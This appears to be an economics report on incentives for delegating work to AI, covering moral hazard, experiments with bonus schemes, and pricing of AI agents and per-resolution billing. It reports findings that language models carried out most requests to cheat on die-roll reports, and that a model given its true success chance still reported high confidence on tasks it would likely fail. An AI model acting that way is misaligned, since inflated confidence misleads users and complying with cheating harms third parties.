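Suppose careful work takes $10 worth of effort and always succeeds, while passable work takes $6 worth and succeeds 80% of the time. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the employer must pay at least $4/0.2 = $20 for success. If AI cuts the effort to $9 and $3, the minimum rises to $30, and some employers in the model then settle for passable work. The minimum rises because AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. If it saved the same amount on both, the minimum would stay at $20.

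### Other people bear the errors

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears some of the consequences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives an example from AI development, where people who label training data can do poor work without bearing the full consequences. The company that hires them can judge the quality of their work only roughly.

Paying users to delegate makes this worse by adding a private benefit to a decision whose costs fall partly on others. In the earlier example, where each error cost the user $100 and other people $200, a $5 payment led her to accept systems with accuracy as low as 82%, when the minimum should have been 89%.

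The payer may have no reason to stop excessive delegation. Suppose a platform earns a $6 commission whenever the user delegates a task and gives her $5 of it. If the system is right 85% of the time, she comes out $3 ahead and the platform $1 ahead, so both would continue even though the extra errors cost other people $10.

Liability can shift some of the loss back to the person who delegates. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that someone who fails to supervise an AI agent may be liable for negligent supervision if it causes harm. The law would expect more supervision when the risk is greater, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more than one that books a holiday.

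In the example, full liability would raise the accuracy she requires from 82% to 0.90 − 8/300 = 87.3%, which is below 89% because she still collects the $5. If she expects to pay for only three in ten of the errors that harm others, she requires 0.90 − 8/160 = 85%. Liability therefore removes much of the problem when victims can identify the error and prove who was responsible, and less when they can't.

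### Misjudging the system

A discount might also change what people believe. A driver who pays less for automated miles could conclude that her insurer has evidence that the system is safe, which is a reasonable guess because the insurer pays for crashes. But the discount reflects average risk over many miles, so she can infer little from it about a crowded street at dusk, and it doesn't mean she can stop watching the road. She can infer even less from a shopping voucher, because the platform doesn't pay for bad purchases.

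None of the studies in this section tests whether people take a discount as a sign that the system is safe, so this part of the argument is conjecture. A researcher could test it by offering two groups the same discount, telling one that it reflects fewer accidents and the other that it is a promotion, and comparing how closely they watch the system.

There is some evidence that a false belief in safety lets errors through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems reviewed drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When told the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in nine. They saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the missed errors led to an average loss of 135 minutes, assuming 600 minutes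 for each one. The reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so every missed error came from not looking up such a line. People may react less strongly than AI reviewers to a stated error rate.

People also misjudge AI even when no discount is involved. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on a user's behalf. In one task, they could bet up to 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them. On average, people bet 32 tokens and expected GPT-4o to bet 36, but it bet 12. In all nine tasks that they had done themselves, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People who took more risks also expected the AI to take more, and people with more experience of AI did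 not predict better.

He and colleagues use a model to show how this can cause over-delegation. A person can delegate a decision, put effort into studying it herself, or make a default choice without studying it. Her loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the best one. If she delegates, that distance is the AI's bias, but she notices only part of the bias.

Suppose a user loses 100 on average by taking the default choice, and she notices half of the AI's bias. If the bias is 21, she would lose 21² = 441 by delegating, but she expects to lose 10.5², or about 110. She wrongly thinks the AI is almost good enough, but still refuses it. If an upgrade reduces the bias to 19, she would lose 361 by delegating, but she expects to lose about 90. She then delegates whenever the effort of studying the decision would outweigh that expected loss. The upgrade leaves her worse off,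 because she loses 361 when she would have lost only 100 with the default.

A payment can have the same effect, although their model doesn't include one. If someone offers her 11 to use the original AI, its apparent cost falls from about 110 to 99, just below the cost of the default. If studying the decision would cost even more, she takes the 11 and loses 441. Such a small payment leads to a large loss because only her mistake had brought her close to delegating.

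The model covers only people who overestimate how closely the AI matches their preferences. A payment could help people who underestimate the match, as in the case for paying people who underrate a system. Participants in the experiment predicted the AI's choices but never delegated their own, so the experiment doesn't show how often overestimating the match leads to a bad decision.

### Cheating through a machine

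The last argument concerns honesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them the reported number in cents for each roll, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who used the program gave it instructions in one of three ways.

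| Who reported the rolls, and how | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| A program, following the person's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A program, trained on example data the person chose | About 50% |
| A program, given a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people let some participants choose between using the program and reporting for themselves. About half of them used it, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Someone writing a rule has to state that a two should be reported as a six, but setting a goal only requires turning a dial towards profit.

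The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one marked "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so a person who set it one notch away was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. There was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more, but the AI was more likely than the human to obey. Three of four language models carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth carried out 79%. In a similar experiment, a 35% tax on earnings went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. People meant the AI to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% when they instructed a person. Across both tasks, human agents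 carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls also reduced cheating considerably.

The first study assigned participants to the program at random, so it gives good evidence that delegating made them less honest. Paying people to set a goal for a program instead of reporting for themselves might therefore increase cheating. But Köbis and colleagues paid participants for high reports and nothing extra for delegating. A flat fee for delegation gives nobody a reason to inflate a result. The findings are more worrying when people earn more for a good result and can have an AI report it.

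### Bad contracts or bad idea?

A defender of payment can reply that unequal measurement and external loss are faults of particular contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't. One employee could earn a bonus for delegating while another checks the output for a fixed salary, so the bonus wouldn't draw anyone away from checking. They also show that strong rewards for output make more sense when the worker owns the asset that careless work would damage. To account for external loss, a payer could replace the flat reward with an amount based on the harm to others. In the running example, a user who delegates to a system that is right 89% of the time would then pay $2 instead of receiving $5.

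This reply doesn't answer the other arguments. People can become less careful with a good system, misjudge it or use it to cheat even if nobody pays them to use it, and a payment that increases use can make all three more common. Paying for accuracy instead may not be enough to prevent this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters working without AI were right 67.3% of the time without an accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus also didn't significantly improve the accuracy of raters who had AI help or reduce their over-reliance on it. But higher stakes reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so the effect of accuracy bonuses probably depends on the task and the size of the bonus.

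## The case that the design of the payment decides the result

On the third view, whether payment helps or harms depends on what a person must do to earn it. In the running example, the person is right 90% of the time, and a $5 payment for each delegated task lowers the accuracy she requires of a system from 87% to 82%. If she instead gets $5 for each right answer she works out herself, the requirement rises to 91.5%, and she turns down some systems that are more accurate than she is. If she gets $5 for each right answer, whether it is hers or the system's, the requirement barely changes, rising to 87.1%.

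### An experiment with three pay schemes

The best evidence for this view is the experiment Holstein and colleagues ran to test their decision rule. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence level, from very low to very high. They could accept the answer or solve the image themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared and they picked a category from a grid.

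The AI was right on half the images. Judging by labels other people had given the same images, people and the AI should do about equally well on ten, the AI should do better on another ten, and people should do better on another ten. Because of the time limit, putting more effort into one image left less time for the others.

Holstein and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80.

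| Scheme | Right answer accepted from the AI | Right answer solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI's confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI's confidence 50% or above | 3p | 3p |

The bonuses changed how often people accepted the AI's answer far more than they changed accuracy.

| Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
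|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people and AI do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Correct where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

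The targeted bonus helped most on images where people do better than the AI, raising accuracy by more than seven percentage points. But it also slowed people down, partly because they found the work more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer who wants the most correct answers in five minutes would therefore rank the schemes in the opposite order from one who wants the lowest error rate.

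Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy are statistically significant, but their effect sizes make that doubtful. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a gap that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance, yet they report 5.0. Their test gives more weight to participants whose scores are more precise, and it may be treating those weights as extra participants. Even on images where people do better, the gain was only a quarter of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

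The drop in acceptance is much too large to be due to chance. The same weighting probably exaggerates the drop, though, because it favours participants who almost never accepted. Averaging the acceptance rates for the three kinds of image gives 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

### Why the fixed bonus invited copying

Under the fixed bonus, a participant earned 3p for accepting a correct answer from the AI and 6p for clicking "solve" and entering the same answer from memory. She could therefore double her pay with an extra click on any image where she trusted the AI. Under the targeted bonus, copying the AI's answer tripled her pay when the answer was correct but the AI's confidence was low, and added nothing when its confidence was high.

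Matching the AI's answer doesn't prove that someone copied it, because two people who classify an image correctly will also agree. The group without a bonus had no reason to copy, so its 17.3% probably reflects ordinary agreement. But some participants described the tactic in their comments, writing that they had chosen to solve images even when they agreed with the AI, because doing so paid more.

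This makes acceptance a poor measure of how much people used the AI. On the images where the AI does better, the fixed bonus cut acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%, while accuracy rose slightly. That rise would be surprising if people had stopped using the AI's answers, so many probably still used them but no longer pressed the button to accept them.

A flat reward for delegating encourages padded use, meaning use of a system only to raise a usage metric or collect a reward. An employee can do a task herself, run it through the system as well, and collect the reward. The payer sees more delegation, although the employee still makes the same decisions in the same way.

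The fixed bonus was also too high. Holstein and colleagues assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds. At that speed, someone who solved 15 images in five minutes and got half right would earn 45p, the same as someone who accepted all 30 of the AI's answers. But participants with the fixed bonus got through an image every 11 seconds while accepting few of the AI's answers. Someone who solved every image at that pace and got half right would earn about 81p. The right bonus depends on how much effort a task takes, which the researchers misjudged even though they controlled the whole experiment.

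### What the experiment leaves open

Holstein and colleagues paid people not to delegate, which is the opposite of what Lemonade or Alibaba does. The results show that people respond strongly to a few pence and look for the easiest way to qualify, but not how much worse their decisions get when someone pays them to delegate. The average participant earned 81p in rewards, and wrong answers harmed nobody else.

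The two bonus schemes also cut the reward for accepting a right answer from 6p to 3p. Some of the drop in acceptance may come from that cut rather than from the bonus.

It is also unclear whether targeting explains the better accuracy. Compared with the group without bonuses on the same images, the targeted group scored 1.3 percentage points higher on images that carried a bonus for them and 1.0 points higher on images that did not. Holstein and colleagues emphasise that only the first difference is statistically significant, but the two differences are similar in size.

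The targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, meaning the AI is right about 40% of the time when it reports 40% confidence. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence scores to achieve this, and nobody stood to gain from distorting them. The owner of a commercial system might have a reason to distort the scores, because owners often earn more when people delegate.

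Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study that situation. In their model, a user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI a fee to try it. She delegates when she thinks the AI's chance of success is at least

1 − (effort − fee)/(value of success)

which is the decision rule for someone who never makes mistakes. The AI knows its real chance of success, reports either high or low confidence, and collects the fee even if it fails.

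Honest reporting can't last in this model. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck for a failure on a high-confidence task. The AI could then claim high confidence on hard tasks without damaging its reputation, so it would have no reason to stay honest.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the AI's role and its true chance of success on each task. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this pattern of reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Users who understood the AI's incentives could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports lacked the information they needed.

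Exaggerating an AI's confidence makes it look better, and a bonus like Holstein and colleagues' would give the vendor another reason to do so. If the AI reports 49% confidence, a user earns 9p for a right answer of her own, but if it reports 51%, she earns only 3p. Exaggeration therefore reduces the reward for working without the AI. A payer who ties rewards to confidence should have someone other than the vendor measure it.

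### Experiments under way

No published experiment seems to have paid people directly for delegating and then measured whether their decisions improved. Several researchers have registered similar trials, but none has posted results.

Chen, Han and Yi (2026) plan the closest test of this claim in *Economic Incentives, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Productivity*. They will assign about 1,200 people to one of three pay schemes and one of four conditions: no AI, AI they must pay for, free AI or subsidised AI. They will measure how often participants use the AI, whether participants hand over the whole task or check and edit the output, and how good the finished work is. The trial is planned to run until the end of December 2026.

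Only about 60 people in each pay scheme will get the subsidy. Chen and colleagues estimate that the trial could detect a difference between schemes in the subsidy's effect on work quality only if the difference were around half a standard deviation or more. The trial may therefore miss a moderate difference of the kind the third view predicts. The public description also doesn't specify whether the subsidy exceeds the AI's price, so that people are paid to use it.

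In *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, Berndt and colleagues (2026) describe a larger trial at a multinational manufacturer. They planned to divide about 1,500 engineering teams into three groups: one without incentives, one with individual incentives, and one with incentives for managers and teams. The incentives encourage engineers to experiment with an AI assistant for tasks such as writing code. The main outcomes are measures of use, such as queries per week and the number of features tried. Secondary outcomes cover productivity, including compile errors, but not whether the finished designs work. The trial should therefore isolate the effect of incentives on use but reveal little about over-delegation.

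*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial at a consulting firm in which half of the employees get credit for building AI agents trained on their own knowledge. The credit is recognition, visibility and opportunities for promotion. This rewards staff for making delegation possible, which might lead them to build many agents that nobody uses.

In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) vary the penalty for errors instead. They planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in pictures, with help from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Participants earn $0.25 for each right answer and lose $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one, depending on their group. They do 30 tasks with the AI available and 30 without, then say how much they would pay to have it for another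 30. The software records separately whether participants look at the AI's answer and whether they fill it in automatically.

The decision rule suggests that the penalties will have a modest effect. Suppose counting the objects takes effort worth five cents. A person should then accept the AI's answer if her own accuracy is at most 80% with the smallest penalty, 77% with the middle one and 75% with the largest. Tripling the penalty changes the choice only for people whose accuracy is between 75% and 80%. Even if the three groups behave alike, penalties larger than these might still work. The trial was due to finish in early October 2026.

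### Comparing the designs

Until such results are available, the decision rule is the best way to compare payments. In the running example, each error also costs other people $200, and the right limit is 89%. The table gives the lowest accuracy the person accepts if she knows how accurate the system is and doesn't check its work.

| Design | Lowest accuracy she accepts |
|---|---|
| No payment | 87% |
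| $5 for each delegated task | 82% |
| $5 for each right result, whoever produced it | 87.1% |
| $200 for each right result, whoever produced it | 89% |
| She pays half of other people's losses from any error | 88.5% |
| She pays all of other people's losses, but only from the system's errors | 95.7% |
| $5 for each delegated task, but only where tests support it | 82% on those tasks, 87% on others |
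| $5 for each delegated task during a trial | 82% during the trial, 87% afterwards |

#### Paying for results

Outcome-based payment depends on the result of a task and not on whether a system performed it. A payment of b for each right result adds b to the person's stake, so the rule becomes:

**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β + b)**

The payment must be large to matter. Reaching the right limit takes $200 for each correct result, or an average of $180 a task. The payer could recover this by cutting the user's fixed pay, but the user would then lose $200 for each mistake, and few employees would accept that. Paying for results also requires someone to judge whether they are correct, which may take months in medicine or law.

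Smaller payments have less effect. Huang and colleagues consider an institution that gives the worker one unit of its own benefit from each success. In their illustrative setting, this raises her stake from 14 to 15, so the expected loss from delegating without checking rises only from 1.4 to 1.5. Some workers change their behaviour and produce better work. But the institution pays for every success, including those of workers who would have done the same anyway, and with some workers it ends up worse off.

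Unlike the other designs, paying for results can correct both too much and too little reliance on AI. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024), almost 1,500 people estimated prices, most of them with advice from an algorithm. Those who earned more for accurate estimates, or competed for a prize, worked longer and relied more on the advice than those on fixed pay. The extra reliance did not make their final estimates significantly more accurate. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues report in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI* that experiments from 1986 and 1990 found the opposite. In those experiments, financial rewards seemed to make people put in unproductive effort instead of relying on the algorithm.

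The rule can explain why larger stakes increase reliance if people dislike following an algorithm. Suppose delegating costs a person $5 in discomfort instead of saving her $3. She then requires the algorithm to be 95% accurate when her stake is $100, but only 91.7% accurate when it is $300. For someone who delegates to save effort, the same increase in stake raises the required accuracy from 87% to 89%. Larger stakes bring both people closer to choosing whichever is more accurate, their own judgment or the algorithm.

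Results-based pay may also help most on difficult cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the accuracy bonus made no significant difference overall. But on the cases that an AI model got wrong, which were also harder for people, raters without AI help were right 67.1% of the time with a bonus and 61.4% without. That difference was only just significant, and since these raters had no AI to rely on, it reflects more careful work rather than better delegation.

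#### Sharing the losses

If the user pays a share k of the $200 that an error costs other people, her stake rises to 100 + 200k dollars. If she pays half, her limit rises to 88.5%, most of the way from 87% to 89%. As with legal liability, this works less well when errors go undetected, and many users couldn't afford to pay for the serious ones.

The penalty must also apply to her own errors. Suppose she pays the full $200 when the system makes a mistake but nothing extra when she makes one. This lowers her expected payoff from accepting by $200 × (1 − P_AI) and leaves her payoff from deciding herself unchanged, so she accepts only if the system is right at least 95.7% of the time. She therefore rejects a system that is right 95% of the time and does a worse job herself, even though the payer set the penalty equal to the real harm.

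A model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* penalises AI output that someone detects. Loss is normally the square of the gap between a performer's skill and perfection, but when AI output is detected, the loss is the gap itself. If the AI's skill is 0.9, detection raises its loss from 0.01 to 0.1. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, its average loss is 0.019. A person whose skill is 0.87 has a loss of about 0.017, so she moves away from an AI that is better than she is. The paper presents the penalty as a way to reduce excessive reliance, and it keeps people practising their own skills. But it also leads people to delegate too little if the aim is to have the better performer do today's task.

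#### Rewarding caught errors

With the check described earlier, which costs $1 and catches half the errors, the person does better by delegating than by working alone if the system is right at least 78.8% of the time. If other people's losses are also counted, the minimum accuracy for delegating with this check should be 80.8%.

A reward of $10 for each error she catches gives her more reason to check, but it also lowers her limit to 76.7%, because she can earn more from a system that makes more errors. If the reward were $50, she would be willing to work with a system that is right only 62% of the time.

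One solution is for employers to plant errors in documents and pay reviewers according to the share they find. That reward wouldn't grow when the system got worse. Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, designed an experiment that uses planted errors to measure how well human resources and finance professionals review documents. An employer would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted ones without getting better at finding real ones.

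An employer could also pay workers for the effort they put into checking. In Huang and colleagues' model, such a reward leads more workers to check and reduces the range of workers whose output gets worse with AI. But Huang and colleagues assume that the employer can observe this effort. In an office, an employer might see only how long a document stayed open, and a worker can leave it open without checking it. The reward also applies only to tasks that workers delegate, so it is partly a payment for delegation.

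#### Paying only where the system has passed a test

A payer can limit the reward to tasks on which the system has done well enough in tests. Of the two doubters who each needed $7 to delegate, the woman with the 92% system would then be paid, but her neighbour with the 80% system would not. The woman might delegate without payment, though, if she saw the test results.

Some employers test whether AI use works before rewarding it. HRD America's *Before rewarding AI use, this company had to prove it worked first* reports on one, where the concern was that people can "run up high token counts" without producing better work.

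The difficulty is deciding which tasks qualify. In the earlier example, the system is right on 98% of routine tasks and 84% of awkward ones. If the payer gives $5 only for routine tasks and the user labels the tasks herself, she gains $2 by calling an awkward task routine, because she loses $6 from the extra errors but saves $3 of effort and collects the $5. An insurer can avoid this if the car records where and when the system was on, but an employer usually relies on staff to describe their own work. Test results also go out of date when the system or the mix of tasks changes.

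#### Ending the payment after a trial

A temporary payment limits how much harm a bad system can do. If the neighbour accepts $7 a task for a trial of 50 tasks, he and the payer lose $350 between them, or $1,350 counting harm to others. That is a lot for a trial, but the loss stops when the payment does. *This company is giving workers a raise for using AI* (Stoller, 2026) describes an "AI salary bump" that Omnisend offers, on top of the annual raise, to staff who prove that they use AI. A raise normally continues long after people have learned to use a tool, so it does not limit harm in the same way.

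A trial works only if people learn enough from it. The woman with the 92% system initially believes it is right 80% of the time. If she revises that belief only half as much as a long trial justifies, as participants did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, her estimate will rise to about 86%, just below the 87% she requires without payment. She will then go back to doing the work herself, and the payer will have spent $7 a task without getting her to keep delegating.

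Reducing the payment gradually would help, since she now needs only $1 a task to continue. A scorecard like the one described earlier might make even that unnecessary. Berndt and colleagues plan to keep collecting data for three months after their incentives end, so their trial should show whether engineers keep using the assistant without a reward.

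## Do prices and vouchers for AI agents steer people to suitable tasks?

Most people who use an AI agent pay for it, and the way a seller charges can encourage delegation as much as a bonus would. In the decision rule, a price is a payment with the sign reversed. If handing over one more task costs the user p, she accepts the system when:

**P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ − p)/(γ + β)**

The relevant price is that of the next task, which can be very different from the user's average price per task. Someone who pays $100 a month and delegates 50 tasks spends an average of $2 on each, but a 51st costs her nothing extra if her plan covers it.

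In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) classified the public prices of companies on the Forbes AI 50 list in September 2026. Of the 29 product lines with enough public information, 16 were subscriptions with a usage quota, seven charged for metered use and one charged for results. Another 23 published no prices, so the mix across the whole list is unknown.

### What one more task costs

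The person from the earlier examples is right 90% of the time, has $100 at stake and saves $3 of effort by delegating. In this example, the agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to do her task. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the task costs $2. OpenAI charges half as much for delayed processing and twice as much for its fast mode. The last row of the table assumes a seller who charges $2 only when the agent succeeds.

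| Pricing model | Price of the next task | Lowest accuracy she accepts | Who pays when the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, within the quota | $0 | 87% | She bears the error, the seller bears the computing |
| Metered, delayed | $1 | 88% | She bears the error and the fee |
| Metered, standard | $2 | 89% | She bears the error and the fee |
| Metered, fast | $4 | 91% | She bears the error and the fee |
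| Price per success | $2 if right, $0 if wrong | 88.8% | She bears the error, the seller forgoes the fee |

Charging a user only when the agent succeeds protects her less than it seems to. If the agent fails, she avoids a $2 fee but still loses $100 from the failure. If she doesn't notice the error, she pays the fee as well.

None of these prices depends on the harm an error does to other people. In the earlier example, where each error also cost others $200, the right limit was 89%. Leaving aside the cost of computing, the standard metered price produces that limit, but only by coincidence. OpenAI would charge the same for two tasks that use the same number of tokens, even if one put $20 of someone else's money at risk and the other $20,000.

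### Flat plans make the next task free, but not the review

Anthropic's Max plan cost $100 a month in November 2026, according to AI Toolbox (2026). Anthropic says the plan provides five times the usage of its cheaper Pro plan "every five hours and every week". Until subscribers reach the five-hour or weekly limit, they can delegate another task at no extra charge.

Suppose a summary of last month's complaints is worth $2 to her if it's right and nothing if it's wrong. The agent gets such jobs right 80% of the time, so an unchecked summary is worth $1.60 on average. Reviewing it would take six minutes, which costs her $3 at $30 an hour. At a metered price of $2, she wouldn't order the summary. Under the flat plan, she orders it and doesn't check it, because checking would cost more than the summary is worth.

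That is harmless if she is the only reader. But if she forwards the summary and a wrong one costs a colleague $10, the average harm is $2 and the benefit is only $1.60. So flat plans encourage people to delegate jobs that are too small to be worth checking, and these jobs are suitable only when errors cost everyone little.

The same feature makes flat plans good for learning about a system. A 50-task trial that could show whether the system is good enough would cost $100 in metered fees, but nothing extra under a subscription with enough unused capacity.

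A subscriber who wants to run more jobs than her quota allows has a reason to choose the most valuable ones. If she is far below the limit and her unused allowance will expire, she may instead look for more things to delegate. Gupta found that the video company HeyGen lets customers carry unused credits forward, while the image generator Midjourney doesn't let them carry forward unused fast processing time.

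*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that subscriptions can give providers an incentive to save costs by settling for lower quality, since a longer and more careful answer brings in no extra money. This is an argument from incentives, and confirming it would require data on quality under different plans.

### Metered use and the discount for waiting

Metered prices discourage trivial jobs, but they also encourage people to pick a cheaper model. The task that costs $2 with GPT-6 Astra costs about four cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna if both use the same number of tokens. For someone who loses $100 with each error, the $1.96 saving justifies losing almost two percentage points of accuracy. If each error also costs other people $200, the saving justifies losing only about 0.7 points.

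The user also pays for failures. If each attempt costs $2, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and she reruns the task until it works, she needs 1.25 attempts and pays $2.50 on average. The seller earns more when she reruns a task or the agent takes unnecessary steps. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) calls this a severe moral hazard, because the customer sees the final output but not how much of the computing was necessary. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that a price per token can make agents wordy.

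The discount for delayed processing is the closest thing to a volume discount in these price lists. Anthropic advertises 50% off for "asynchronous processing of large volumes of requests", and OpenAI also offers 50% off. These discounts suit large batches of similar jobs that can wait, such as sorting old customer reviews by topic. Because the results arrive later, users can't watch the work and step in, so they have to do all the checking afterwards.

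For simple jobs, though, the discount is tiny compared with the cost of the staff time needed to check the results. Suppose a shop wants to sort 10,000 reviews, each needing 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the job costs $4.40 at the standard price and $2.20 with the discount. Checking every result for ten seconds would take almost 28 hours. It would be more sensible to check a random sample of 200, which would take 33 minutes and almost certainly reveal a mistake that affects 5% of the reviews. But the low price gives the shop no reason to check even that sample, although it makes the job easy to delegate.

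Sellers can also charge for autonomy. Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, will charge credits when the more autonomous of two types of agent connects to its software, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026). Such a charge raises the price of delegating, whether or not the agent is good at the task.

### A price per resolved case

Gupta found sellers charging for outcomes only in customer service, apparently because it is easier there to observe a result that buyer and seller can both accept as a basis for billing. In this field, a manager chooses to delegate work to an agent, but the company's customers bear the consequences of its answers.

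Salesforce sells its Agentforce agents in several ways. Salesforce (2025) set a price of $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a customer can instead pay $2 per conversation, or $125 a month for each employee with unmetered use of agents. In July 2026 Salesforce added a Help Agent that costs $2 per resolved case, however many actions it takes.

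The buyer pays for failed attempts under the first two tariffs but not under the last. Salesforce reports that Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. At that rate, a buyer would pay an average of $1.40 per inquiry under the last tariff, compared with $2 under the price per conversation.

Charging per resolution moves some risk to the seller and gives it a reason to improve the agent. But it also lets the buyer cheaply send the agent cases it will probably fail. Suppose the agent resolves only 20% of billing disputes, and each resolution saves the company a $6 human reply. At $0.99 per resolution, the company gains an average of about $1 for every dispute it sends to the agent first. The other 80% of customers waste time before they reach a person. If that time is worth $2 to each of them, customers lose an average of $1.60 per dispute. The fee is a transfer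 from buyer to seller, so the company, the seller and the customers together lose an average of $0.40 per dispute, even though the company and the seller both gain.

#### How a customer who gives up is counted

The price also depends on what "resolved" means. Intercom's customer service agent, Fin, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies that the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". For companies that use Fin with another firm's help desk, this means 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer.

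So if a customer reads a useless answer, sighs and closes the window, Intercom counts the case as resolved and charges for it. Sher confirms this in answer to a question about frustrated customers. There are exceptions in the buyer's favour:

- Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects frustration and passes the case on.
- It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.
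- Silence after a question from Fin, as opposed to an answer, doesn't count as a resolution.

In one exception, Intercom marks a case as resolved even though the customer wanted a person. This happens when a setting makes Fin ask for more information first and the customer leaves without providing it.

Salesforce's launch announcement promised that if a customer "walks away unhappy, there is no charge". The formal definition that Martin obtained from the company is narrower. The buyer pays if the two sides exchanged at least two turns of messages and the customer's last feedback was not "explicitly negative". If the customer asked for a person, the buyer pays only if the last feedback was explicitly positive. A customer who leaves unhappy without saying so therefore costs the buyer $2, once two hours have passed in a text chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about someone who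 closes the tab and goes to a competitor, a Salesforce executive replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next".

Suppose 100 customers contact a company. The agent solves the problem for 60 of them, 15 give up without saying so after a proper exchange, and 25 ask for a person. Intercom and Salesforce would both charge for 75 resolutions. The buyer would see a success rate of 75% when the true rate is 60%, and would pay Intercom $1.24 or Salesforce $2.50 for each case the agent solved.

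That overcharge is a minor problem for the buyer. A bigger concern is that the seller earns a fee when a customer gives up, but nothing when she asks for a person. The buyer also saves the cost of a human reply, so in the short run both gain if the button for reaching a person is hard to find. Intercom counters this incentive by not charging when a customer returns to the conversation or when frustration is detected, and it recommends on its help page handing frustrated customers over early. But a phone call the next day wouldn't cancel the charge, because the customer hasn't returned to the same conversation.

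The published terms don't give the share of silent customers who left without help, which is the number buyers most need. Buyers could estimate it by contacting a random sample of these customers a few days later, or by counting how many got in touch again by any route. Salesforce offers transcripts when a buyer disputes a bill, but transcripts don't show why a customer stopped replying.

For sales leads, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and passes the prospect to the sales team, and $0.99 when Fin decides that the prospect doesn't. If Fin approved too many prospects, Intercom would earn more and the sales team would waste time. But the buyer writes the criteria and can check whether the leads turn into sales.

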